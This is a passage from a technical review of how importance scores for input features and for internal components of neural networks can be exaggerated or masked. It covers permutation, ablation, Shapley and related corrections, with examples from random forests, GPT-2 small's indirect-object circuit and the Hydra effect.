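To see whether more data would help, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, correlation made the pair rank above the three stronger features. The effect was largest for the score built into random forests, which tests each tree on the examples left out of its training. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's average rank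 (higher means more important) fell as the samples grew but never went below 5, although the correct value is 4. This makes sense because new examples follow the same distribution as the old ones and rarely fall where data are missing.

### Why flexible models go wrong

A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. Hooker and Mentch made the target depend on $x_1$ alone and added an irrelevant $x_2$ that had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained 100 forests on 200 points each. When plotted with $x_1$ on one axis and $x_2$ on the other, the training points lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. The forests learned roughly the right function near the diagonal, but in the two corners without training points, their predictions also depended on $x_2$.

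A tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must stretch to the diagonal to contain any points. Shuffling $x_2$ might move an example from (0.9, 0.9), where the target is about 0.9, to (0.9, 0.1). In some trees, the rectangle there stretches up to the points near (0.9, 0.9), so the prediction stays near 0.9. In others, it stretches left to the points near (0.1, 0.1), so the prediction drops to about 0.1. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts about 0.5, and $x_2$ gets a positive score even though the target doesn't depend on it.

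This doesn't fully explain the ten-feature result, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both matter. If the target is their sum, the right answer at (0.9, 0.1) is 1. Some trees predict 1.8 and others 0.2, but averaging equal numbers of each still gives 1. Hooker and Mentch also argue that two correlated features jointly account for more of the variation in the target than two uncorrelated ones would. The trees therefore split on them more often, and the forest's predictions flatten out less near the ends of the features' ranges.

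Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data, the spread between the networks' predictions grew sharply away from the diagonal. Squared error penalises misses in both directions, so erratic predictions raise the importance score even if they are right on average. A linear model continues the same slope into the empty corners, which is correct here because the true function is linear but would be wrong if it were curved.

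The exaggeration matters when analysts use the scores to discard features. Hooker and colleagues point out that an analyst who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature could keep both members of a correlated pair, though each adds little to the other, and discard an independent feature that predicts better. Exaggeration is harder to confirm in real data. In a data set of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, the forest's built-in score ranked temperature as important, while a score based on retraining ranked it as quite unimportant. That disagreement doesn't prove exaggeration, because retraining also gives a low score to any feature that others can replace.

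"Exaggerated" here means higher than the true function would score. Hooker and colleagues say they are not auditing a fixed model, and in an audit it is less clear whether the scores are exaggerated. The forest in the simpler simulation does use $x_2$. Its trees split on $x_2$, and its predictions change when $x_2$ changes, though mainly in the corners, where real examples hardly ever fall. The score therefore accurately measures how the forest behaves on shuffled data but is a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary data.

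### A test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a way to check whether shuffling a feature makes a random forest extrapolate. A tree's prediction comes from the training examples in the same leaf, meaning the group to which its splits assign the new example. If those training examples are far from the new one, the tree is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

1. Before training, add a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else.
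2. Shuffle one real feature. For each example, compute the average distance to the training examples that share a leaf with it, over all the trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
4. Compare the two distances for each example. Randomly swap the labels within these pairs many times, and count how often the average difference is as extreme as the observed one. That proportion is the p-value.

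A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moves examples further from the relevant training data than shuffling an independent column does.

In a simulation with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for those two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.25 the result was unclear, with the middle half of the p-values between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The test also flagged two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of a random angle. Together they trace a circle, and shuffling one moves points off it.

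Foote and Krizanc check their test against conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among examples whose other features are similar. They treat this as the true importance, which is questionable. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.75, a model that matches the true function everywhere scores 2 under ordinary shuffling and $2(1 - r^2)$, or 0.875, when the replacement values preserve the correlation. Since the two scores differ even for this model, a gap between them is weak evidence of exaggeration.

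Another of their simulations gives better evidence. It has two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features, all with the same variance. If the target is a plain sum of the features, as in their first simulation, ordinary shuffling would give all eight the same score under the true function, but the forest's permutation scores rank the two independent features last.

The test needs tree leaves, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. It also weakens as the number of features grows, because distances between points become more alike. In simulations with 10 to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose steadily. Foote and Krizanc suggest first compressing the features into a few combinations. They reduced 630 genes in a prostate cancer data set to seven combinations this way, but the resulting scores don't describe individual genes.

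### Unnatural values inside a network

Ablation can exaggerate importance in the same way. Li and Janson divide the damage from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that never arose in training.

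Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance when the replacement value misleads the network as well as removing information. For example, a classifier might have only two possible inputs and rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. If it handles the loss of that component's information sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, this removes the same information, but the classifier gives the wrong answer with certainty, and the loss is infinite.

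Replacement values are often unnatural in combination even when each one is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument. If the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that some combinations fall outside every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In experiments with three common kinds of intervention, the altered activations also differed measurably from natural ones.

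Moving activations away from their natural values can be harmless, since the output stays the same if later weights ignore the direction of the change. Li and Janson add that a rule against unnatural states would exclude nearly every ablation, because the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value. The danger is that the intervention activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

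They construct a small network with four inputs and three units, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Only four inputs occur naturally, and $h_3$ is 1 in all of them, so it carries no information. Here is what happens if we zero it:

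| Input $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | Class | Normal units | Normal score | Units with $h_3 = 0$ | Score with $h_3 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 1 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The third unit never fires on natural inputs, but zeroing $h_3$ switches it on for both class A inputs, and their scores rise three- to fivefold. Measuring the change in output would make $h_3$ look very important. Mean ablation would leave $h_3$ at 1 and change nothing.

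Grant and colleagues intervene on this network differently, by adding the average difference between the classes to each class B input. Both inputs flip to class A. One flips through the first unit, which class A inputs also use. The other flips only because the third unit fires, so the result is weak evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

### Optimal ablation

Mean ablation is safe in that example, but an average can also be a value that no input produces. Li and Janson therefore propose choosing the constant that does the least harm:

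$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_A(X, a), \mathcal{M}(X))\right]$$

$a^*$ is the replacement value that keeps the ablated network's outputs as close as possible to the intact network's, on average over the task. There is no formula for it, so the component's mean is used as a starting point and improved by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$, because inserting a random value amounts to choosing a new constant each time, and none of those constants does better. Every such replacement removes all the component's information about the input, so any loss above the optimal score must come from spoofing.

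Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The loss measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact network. For the row on changed names, they replaced the component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names.

| Replacement | Average loss over components | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
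|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Changed names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, at least 89% of the zero-ablation score and 67% of the mean-ablation score come from the replacement value rather than from lost information. Both figures are lower bounds because even the best constant may disrupt later layers somewhat. When the names are changed, the median component scores about the same as under optimal ablation, but the average is eight times as high, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

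The choice of method also affects how the components rank. Rankings from changed names had a correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation, 0.825 with those from mean ablation, and 0.590 with those from zero ablation. Changed names are not a perfect standard, but zero ablation clearly doesn't just scale every score by the same factor.

Training the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, also makes zero a less disruptive value. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also favors spreading computation over many components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

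Optimal ablation gives a component a score of zero if its output is the same on every prompt in the task, even if the network fails without it. This is because the best constant to replace the output with is the output itself. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the search for a constant may find one that activates an unused mechanism. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity.

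### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways that were silent on every test prompt in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They then intervened on the models' activations to change their answers, and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

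On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying misleading interventions in all four models, because those interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations than the others did. This is a reason to be cautious about TRIP, which measures how far shuffling moves the data but not whether the model's predictions on the shuffled data are wrong.

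Liu and Chen also used gradient descent to search for directions in the activations that would change the answer. On the same task, when the planted pathways worked through visibly abnormal units, 81–100% of the successful directions relied mainly on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches by gradient descent, though it adjusts only a constant. If a network contained dormant mechanisms, this search might well find them.

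Liu and Chen found little sign of such mechanisms in the unmodified models. Among successful interventions of the standard kinds, at most 0.8% depended heavily on units outside their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80–94% of the misleading successes that involved units outside their normal range. It detected at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The interventions also moved activations towards those of another input instead of zeroing them, so the result is not evidence that zero ablation is safe.

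### Errors in both directions

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a similar dilemma for inputs. When features are highly correlated, ordinary shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. Conditional shuffling largely avoids this but can substantially underestimate importance.

Extrapolation makes high scores ambiguous, just as masking does low ones. A high score might mean that the model depends on the feature for ordinary inputs, or only that it handles strange combinations of feature values badly. Both errors can affect the same score. If a forest uses several near-copies of a feature, splitting its reliance among them lowers each copy's score, and extrapolation may raise it again. The final score doesn't show how large each effect was.

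For components, optimal ablation helps with exaggerated scores but not with scores that are too low. It never gives a higher score than zero, mean or resample ablation. If a component scores near zero under any of these because another component can compensate for its loss, it will also score near zero under optimal ablation.

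## Do corrected measures of input importance solve the problem?

Statisticians have proposed several corrections for masking and extrapolation, and the two-feature example makes them easy to compare. The target is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary permutation gives each feature a score of 2, leave-one-out with refitting gives each 0.19, and dropping both raises the error by 3.8.

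### Shuffling among similar examples

Conditional permutation swaps a feature's values only between examples whose other features are alike. A January day might get the temperature of another winter day, but not of a day in July. In the two-feature example, $x_1 = 0.9x_2 + e$, where $e$ is the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't predict and has variance 0.19. Shuffling among examples with the same $x_2$ replaces $e$ with an independent value $e'$ and changes nothing else, so each feature scores

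$$\mathrm{Var}(e - e') = 2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.38$$

This is exactly twice the leave-one-out score. Conditional permutation avoids unrealistic inputs and needs no retraining, but masking affects it just as much. In the Celsius model, for example, days with the same Fahrenheit reading also have the same Celsius reading, so shuffling Celsius among them changes nothing. Celsius therefore scores zero, even though it is the only input the model uses.

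Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, introduced the method and used the forest's own trees to decide which examples are alike. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the procedure in two steps:

1. Test which other features are associated with the feature of interest, and keep those whose association passes a chosen threshold.
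2. In each tree, collect every value at which the tree splits on one of the kept features. These values divide the data into a grid of cells. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell.

The score depends on the size of the cells. In the example, splitting only at $x_2 = 0$ gives two large cells and a score of 0.97 instead of 0.38. With many related features, small cells contain too few examples to shuffle, while shuffling within large cells makes the model extrapolate again. Gregorutti and colleagues add that the method is hard to use with several hundred features because of the computation it requires. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting $x_1$ from the other features and shuffling only the prediction errors. This works if the spread of those errors doesn't depend on the other features.

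The best argument for conditional permutation is that analysts often want to know what a feature adds to the others. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where patients with more complications after surgery also die more often. The association disappears once the analysis accounts for severity of illness, so a model that includes severity gains little from the complication rate. Debeer and Strobl imagine a company choosing between two new screening tests for a disease. It should choose the test more strongly associated with the disease, unless it will use the new test alongside an established one, in which case it should choose the one that adds more to the established test.

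A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows a benefit and a drawback of conditional permutation. The target depends on $x_4$ and $x_5$, two of five features. Feature $x_3$ is a close copy of $x_4$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close copies of each other and unrelated to the target. A linear model trained on these data included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is almost zero on unpermuted examples. Ordinary permutation broke this cancellation and made $x_1$ and $x_2$ look relevant. Conditional permutation avoided this error and identified $x_5$. But the conditional score of $x_4$ should be only about 1% of that of $x_5$, because $x_3$ contains nearly the same information as $x_4$.

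Some papers also defend ordinary permutation. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that higher scores for correlated features can be useful in genetics, where a group of correlated markers may help locate the variant that matters. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* calls it "not outright wrong" to credit a feature that has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does, since there are different concepts of importance.

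### Removing features as a group

Another option is to treat the correlated features as one. Dropping both and refitting the model gives the pair a score of 3.8, the full drop in performance from losing them. Shuffling both together in the fixed model, so that each example gets another example's pair of values, gives 7.6. Shuffling them together keeps the pairs realistic, but it can still create unrealistic combinations with other features.

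Shuffling a group also reverses the dilution caused by exact copies. Shuffling ten copies together gives a score of 2, the same as for a single column with no copies, no matter how the model divides its weight among the ten.

The analyst has to choose the group. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with the group, and recomputing the leave-one-out score each time. A sharp rise in the score indicates that the features share information. In the example, the score rises from 0.19 to 3.8 when the second feature is added. This search could miss redundancy that doesn't show up in pairwise correlations, as in the earlier example with ten features.

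A group score also doesn't show which members the model uses. If the target is $x_1$ plus noise and the model ignores $x_2$, the pair scores 1, but this doesn't reveal that the model relies only on $x_1$.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For features, the winnings are the reduction in error. We start with a constant prediction, add the features one at a time, refit the model after each addition, and credit each feature with the reduction in error when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

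In the example, there are two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, the best model is $1.9x_1$, which reduces the error by $1.9^2 = 3.61$. If it comes last, it reduces the error by only 0.19. The average is

$$\frac{3.61 + 0.19}{2} = 1.9$$

The other feature also gets 1.9, so together they account for the full 3.8. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes this argument for using Shapley values instead of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out misses the high value of a correlated group because it measures only what each feature adds after all the others.

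Shapley values also divide credit among copies while preserving the total. If a feature worth 1 appears as ten exact copies, whichever copy is added first gets all the credit. Each copy is added first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.1. An unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.4 would score 0.16 and rank above every copy.

The drawback appears when $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0. The target is now $x_1$ plus noise, and the best model with both features ignores $x_2$. But $x_2$ still reduces the error by 0.81 when it is added first, because it is a good substitute for $x_1$, and by nothing when it is added last. Its Shapley value is therefore about 0.41, compared with 0.60 for $x_1$. As the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 0.5. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes credit for a feature that the model never uses as a severe drawback.

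That objection is convincing if the analyst wants to explain the fitted model. If the analyst wants to describe the data, giving $x_2$ some credit is fair, because $x_2$ would be useful if $x_1$ were unavailable.

Supporters often point out that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full set of features.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
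- **Dummy:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if two measures of value are added together, so are the scores.

The unused $x_2$ doesn't count as a dummy because it adds something when $x_1$ is absent.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the Shapley axioms, which were designed for dividing winnings, suit statistical models. The axioms involve every subset of features, but most subsets give poor models, and it is unclear why an analyst should care how the scores behave on them. It is also unclear why importance should add up when features interact. A Shapley value of 7.2 lacks the simple meaning of a leave-one-out score of 7.2, which is the rise in error from dropping a feature. Shapley values are also slow to compute. With $d$ features, an exact calculation for one feature involves $2^{d-1}$ subsets of the others, and even an accurate estimate can require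 thousands of refits.

Efficiency can make Shapley values small when the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.9, with both coefficients equal to 1, the pair is worth only 0.2, so each Shapley value is 0.1, even though changing either feature moves the prediction as much as before. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that this would be especially misleading if someone could later control the two features separately.

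Some versions avoid refitting by keeping the trained model and averaging its predictions over possible values of the missing features, as Ewald and colleagues explain. Drawing those values from the whole data set gives the unused $x_2$ a score of zero, but it creates unrealistic inputs. Drawing them from similar examples keeps the inputs realistic, but $x_2$ gets 0.41 again.

### Taking the correlation out

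Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a decorrelated version of leave-one-out. It estimates what the leave-one-out score would have been if the feature had been independent of the others but had the same effect on the target:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\mathbb{E}_{x_2}\left[(\mu(x_1, x_2) - \mu_0(x_2))^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from both features, and $\mu_0(x_2)$ is its average over all values of $x_1$ with $x_2$ held fixed. The two expectations are taken separately, so every value of $x_1$ is paired with every value of $x_2$. In the example, $\mu - \mu_0$ is $x_1$, so each feature scores 1 however strongly the two are correlated. If $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0, $x_2$ scores 0.

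Many of those combinations never occur in the data, so the score again depends on extrapolation. In one simulation, Verdinelli and Wasserman set the target to five times one feature, plus noise, and set a second feature to three times the square of the first, plus noise. The correlation between the two features is zero, but the second largely determines the size of the first. The decorrelated score was far too low because it depended on predictions in a large region with almost no data.

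They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend a simpler change, dividing the leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In the example, that gives $0.19 / 0.19 = 1$. The calculation doesn't extrapolate beyond the data, and it recovers the squared coefficient in any linear model, though correlation can still distort the score in other models. In a linear simulation, standard random forests underestimated the score by more as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to the residuals, fixed this.

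For exact copies, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept a similar result for the decorrelated score, arguing that a feature's importance can't be estimated when the feature is perfectly correlated with others. This is reasonable if the question is about the data, but a trained model puts a definite weight on each copy.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* works with the trained model instead. It divides the range of $x_1$ into narrow intervals. For each data point in an interval, it compares the model's predictions at the interval's two ends, leaving the other features unchanged. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages along the range to get a curve, whose variance is the basic score. A more elaborate version also counts interactions. In the running example, each feature scores 1, and the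 model is only evaluated on inputs close to real ones. In the paper's experiments, the rankings agreed with those from permutation when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it didn't. Dilution is still a problem, since a copy with a tenth of the weight scores 0.01.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, replace the single leave-one-out score with three numbers. They measure how much a feature reduces the error when added to different subsets of the other features, and look for the subsets that make this reduction smallest and largest. Let $L_\varnothing$ be the reduction when the feature is used alone. Then

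$$U = L_{\min}, \qquad R = L_\varnothing - L_{\min}, \qquad S = L_{\max} - L_\varnothing$$

$U$ is the feature's unique contribution. $R$ is redundancy, the part that other features can replace, and $S$ is synergy, the part that appears only in combination with others.

| Case | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature, coefficients 1 and 1, correlation 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.42 | 0 |
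| Either feature, coefficients 1 and 1, correlation −0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |
| $x_2$, coefficients 1 and 0, correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The leave-one-out score is 0.19 in the first two cases, but this method shows that the features can replace each other in one case and are needed together in the other. However, the last row shows that an unused feature can have a large redundant part, so this method also describes what the data make possible rather than what one model does.

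Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues tried the method on simulated detector readings from about 4.75 million protons and pions. Momentum contributed little by itself to telling the particles apart, but had strong synergy with velocity. This makes physical sense, because momentum and velocity together determine a particle's mass.

Searching every subset takes too long when there are many features, so the method adds features one at a time and stops when the change looks like chance. On the data sets tested, this gave the same results as the full search. It could still miss combinations of three or more features. For example, if the target is whether three coins show an odd number of heads, the first coin is useful only when both of the others are included. Adding just one of them would make no difference, so the search would stop too early.

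### The range over good models

Fisher and colleagues use the name "model class reliance" for their range of permutation scores over good models. Their formula for linear models gives these ranges for $x_1$ when both coefficients of the true function are 1:

| Correlation | Extra error allowed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 2.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 2.94 |
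| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 7.41 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, every good linear model relies on $x_1$ if the tolerance is strict enough. The range of reliance across good models depends less on how the analyst happened to fit the model than a single score does, but it doesn't show where a particular model falls within that range.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which applies conditional permutation to each model. For the last row, this version narrows the range to 0–0.76. Most of the disagreement between the models comes from information that both features carry.

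### Why the corrections pull against each other

To isolate the effect of $x_1$, an analyst has to change it while holding $x_2$ fixed. But when the two features usually move together, few realistic inputs differ in only one of them. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of $x_1$ among examples with the same $x_2$ is only 0.44, compared with 1 overall. Conditional permutation varies $x_1$ only within that narrow range, so it gives $x_1$ a small score. Ordinary permutation varies $x_1$ over its whole range, but many of the resulting inputs are unrealistic.

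When two features are exact copies, no score based only on predictions for realistic inputs can distinguish a model that uses the first copy from one that uses the second. To tell the models apart, an analyst must either try inputs in which the copies differ or look inside the model.

| Measure | Each feature, coefficients 1 and 1 | $x_1$ and $x_2$, coefficients 1 and 0 | Unrealistic inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
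| Ordinary permutation | 2 | 2 and 0 | yes |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.38 and 0 | no |
| Leave-one-out | 0.19 | 0.19 and 0 | no |
| Leave-one-out divided by unexplained variance | 1 | 1 and 0 | no |
| Decorrelated leave-one-out | 1 | 1 and 0 | yes |
| Accumulated local effects | 1 | 1 and 0 | only small departures |
| Shapley values with refitting | 1.9 | 0.60 and 0.41 | no |

Two of these measures, dividing by the unexplained variance and accumulating local effects, seem to avoid the conflict. Both start with small changes and scale them up. That works here because the function is linear, but in a complicated model the effects of small changes may poorly predict the effects of large ones. Division also multiplies errors in the leave-one-out estimate by about five at a correlation of 0.9 and by about fifty at 0.99.

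### Which corrections work for components?

Corrections that require refitting are hard to apply to the parts of a network. Retraining a language model without one attention head produces a different network, whose other heads may have different functions. Model class reliance has the same problem. An analyst could train many networks and compare how much they rely on an input, but can't easily do the same for a head, because the fifth head in one network has no natural counterpart in another.

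Conditional permutation needs no retraining. To apply it to an attention head, an analyst would replace the head's output with its output on another prompt where the other components behave similarly. The analyst would have to leave later components out of the matching, since the head's output partly determines their values. Matching thousands of internal values would be very difficult. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, which suggests that even a successful match would often produce a replacement almost identical to the original, and a score close to zero.

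Decorrelated leave-one-out is easier to adapt, but in a frozen network it is a form of resample ablation and carries the same risk of putting the network in unnatural states. Accumulated local effects would require making small changes to a component's output. An attention head's output is a vector, so the experimenter would have to choose which direction to change it in.

For components inside a network, the equivalent of removing a group of inputs is ablating several components together, which only requires running the network with those components replaced. The groups are hard to find, because two attention heads can perform the same function without having correlated outputs.

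An experimenter could in principle estimate Shapley values by ablating components in many random orders. Sampling would be necessary because the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small form about $10^{47}$ subsets. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection to poor submodels is stronger here, since a network missing half its components may hardly work without retraining. A component's Shapley value could then include effects that it has only in such damaged networks.

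The search for redundancy and synergy may be the most useful of these methods to adapt. An experimenter could measure the effect of ablating a head in the intact network, then measure it again after ablating other components. If the effect is larger when another component is ablated, the head and that component may be able to replace each other. This test doesn't require retraining or correlation between their outputs, but each comparison still depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the ablated components.

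## What happens when a component of a language model is removed?

Removing one attention head from a trained transformer usually does little damage. Michel, Levy and Neubig showed this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) with a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. They zeroed one head at a time and measured the BLEU score, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those raised it.

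Removing many heads together did more harm. BLEU fell to around 30 when only a fifth of the encoder's heads were left. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads across the whole model before performance suffered noticeably, and about 40% in BERT, a language model that they tested on judging whether one sentence implies another. Performance dropped sharply beyond those points. They chose which heads to remove with a gradient-based estimate of importance, which worked better than ranking the heads by how much performance fell when each was removed alone.

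The paper describes most heads as redundant given the rest of the model. A head could be redundant because it does nothing or because other heads can do its work. If the other 88 encoder heads did nothing, removing most of them together would also be harmless. The fall in BLEU suggests that some of them mattered, although it could also be the sum of losses too small to detect one at a time.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. They attached an adjustable gate to every head, added a penalty for open gates, and kept training the encoder until most of the gates closed. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or to a verb's subject. But because training continued, the remaining heads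 could adapt, and some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

This makes the result closer to leave-one-out with refitting than to ablation. It shows how few heads an encoder can be trained to work with, not how many the original encoder used. Models trained from scratch with the same small number of heads translated worse than models pruned to that number. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a partial explanation from a simplified mathematical model, in which a trained network needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data and the rest can be removed.

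### Indirect object identification

To tell unused heads from replaceable ones, researchers need a task whose computation they can follow head by head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small performs one such task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with the indirect object, "John", rather than the subject, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

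GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "Mary", record that "Mary" came before it |
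| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "Mary", use that record to find the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "Mary" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "John", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "John" and lower its logit |
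| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The first heads Wang and colleagues found were the name movers. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) caused the largest drops. These heads copy almost any name they attend to, not just "John".

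Several groups contain multiple heads that do the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once with mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept information about the grammar but removed information about the original names. They were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

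Wang and colleagues then repeated the search for direct effects in the damaged network. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The researchers kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another group, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to the subject. The negative name movers lowered the right answer's logit less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

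Ablating one head at a time does little to reveal the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact network, and this ranking separates the eight backup heads from the others only slightly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for MLP layers. GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed completely when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. They did not investigate why.

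### The Hydra effect

Results from GPT-2 small on one narrow task might not generalise to larger models or other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

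They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. They calculated it by converting the layer's output alone to logits with the model's own final steps, keeping the normalisation at its usual scale. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. They used resample ablation, taking the replacement values from 15 other prompts.

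McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and might also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

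When a middle layer was ablated, changes in the direct effects of all later layers together made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect, measured across all prompts. If a layer's direct effect was 1 logit, ablating it would lower the output logit by only about 0.3.

The size of the response was also very predictable. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The restoration was still only partial, on average, at every layer past the thirteenth.

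The name "Hydra effect" describes only part of this response. Growth in later attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that normally lower the favoured token's logit and now lowered it less.

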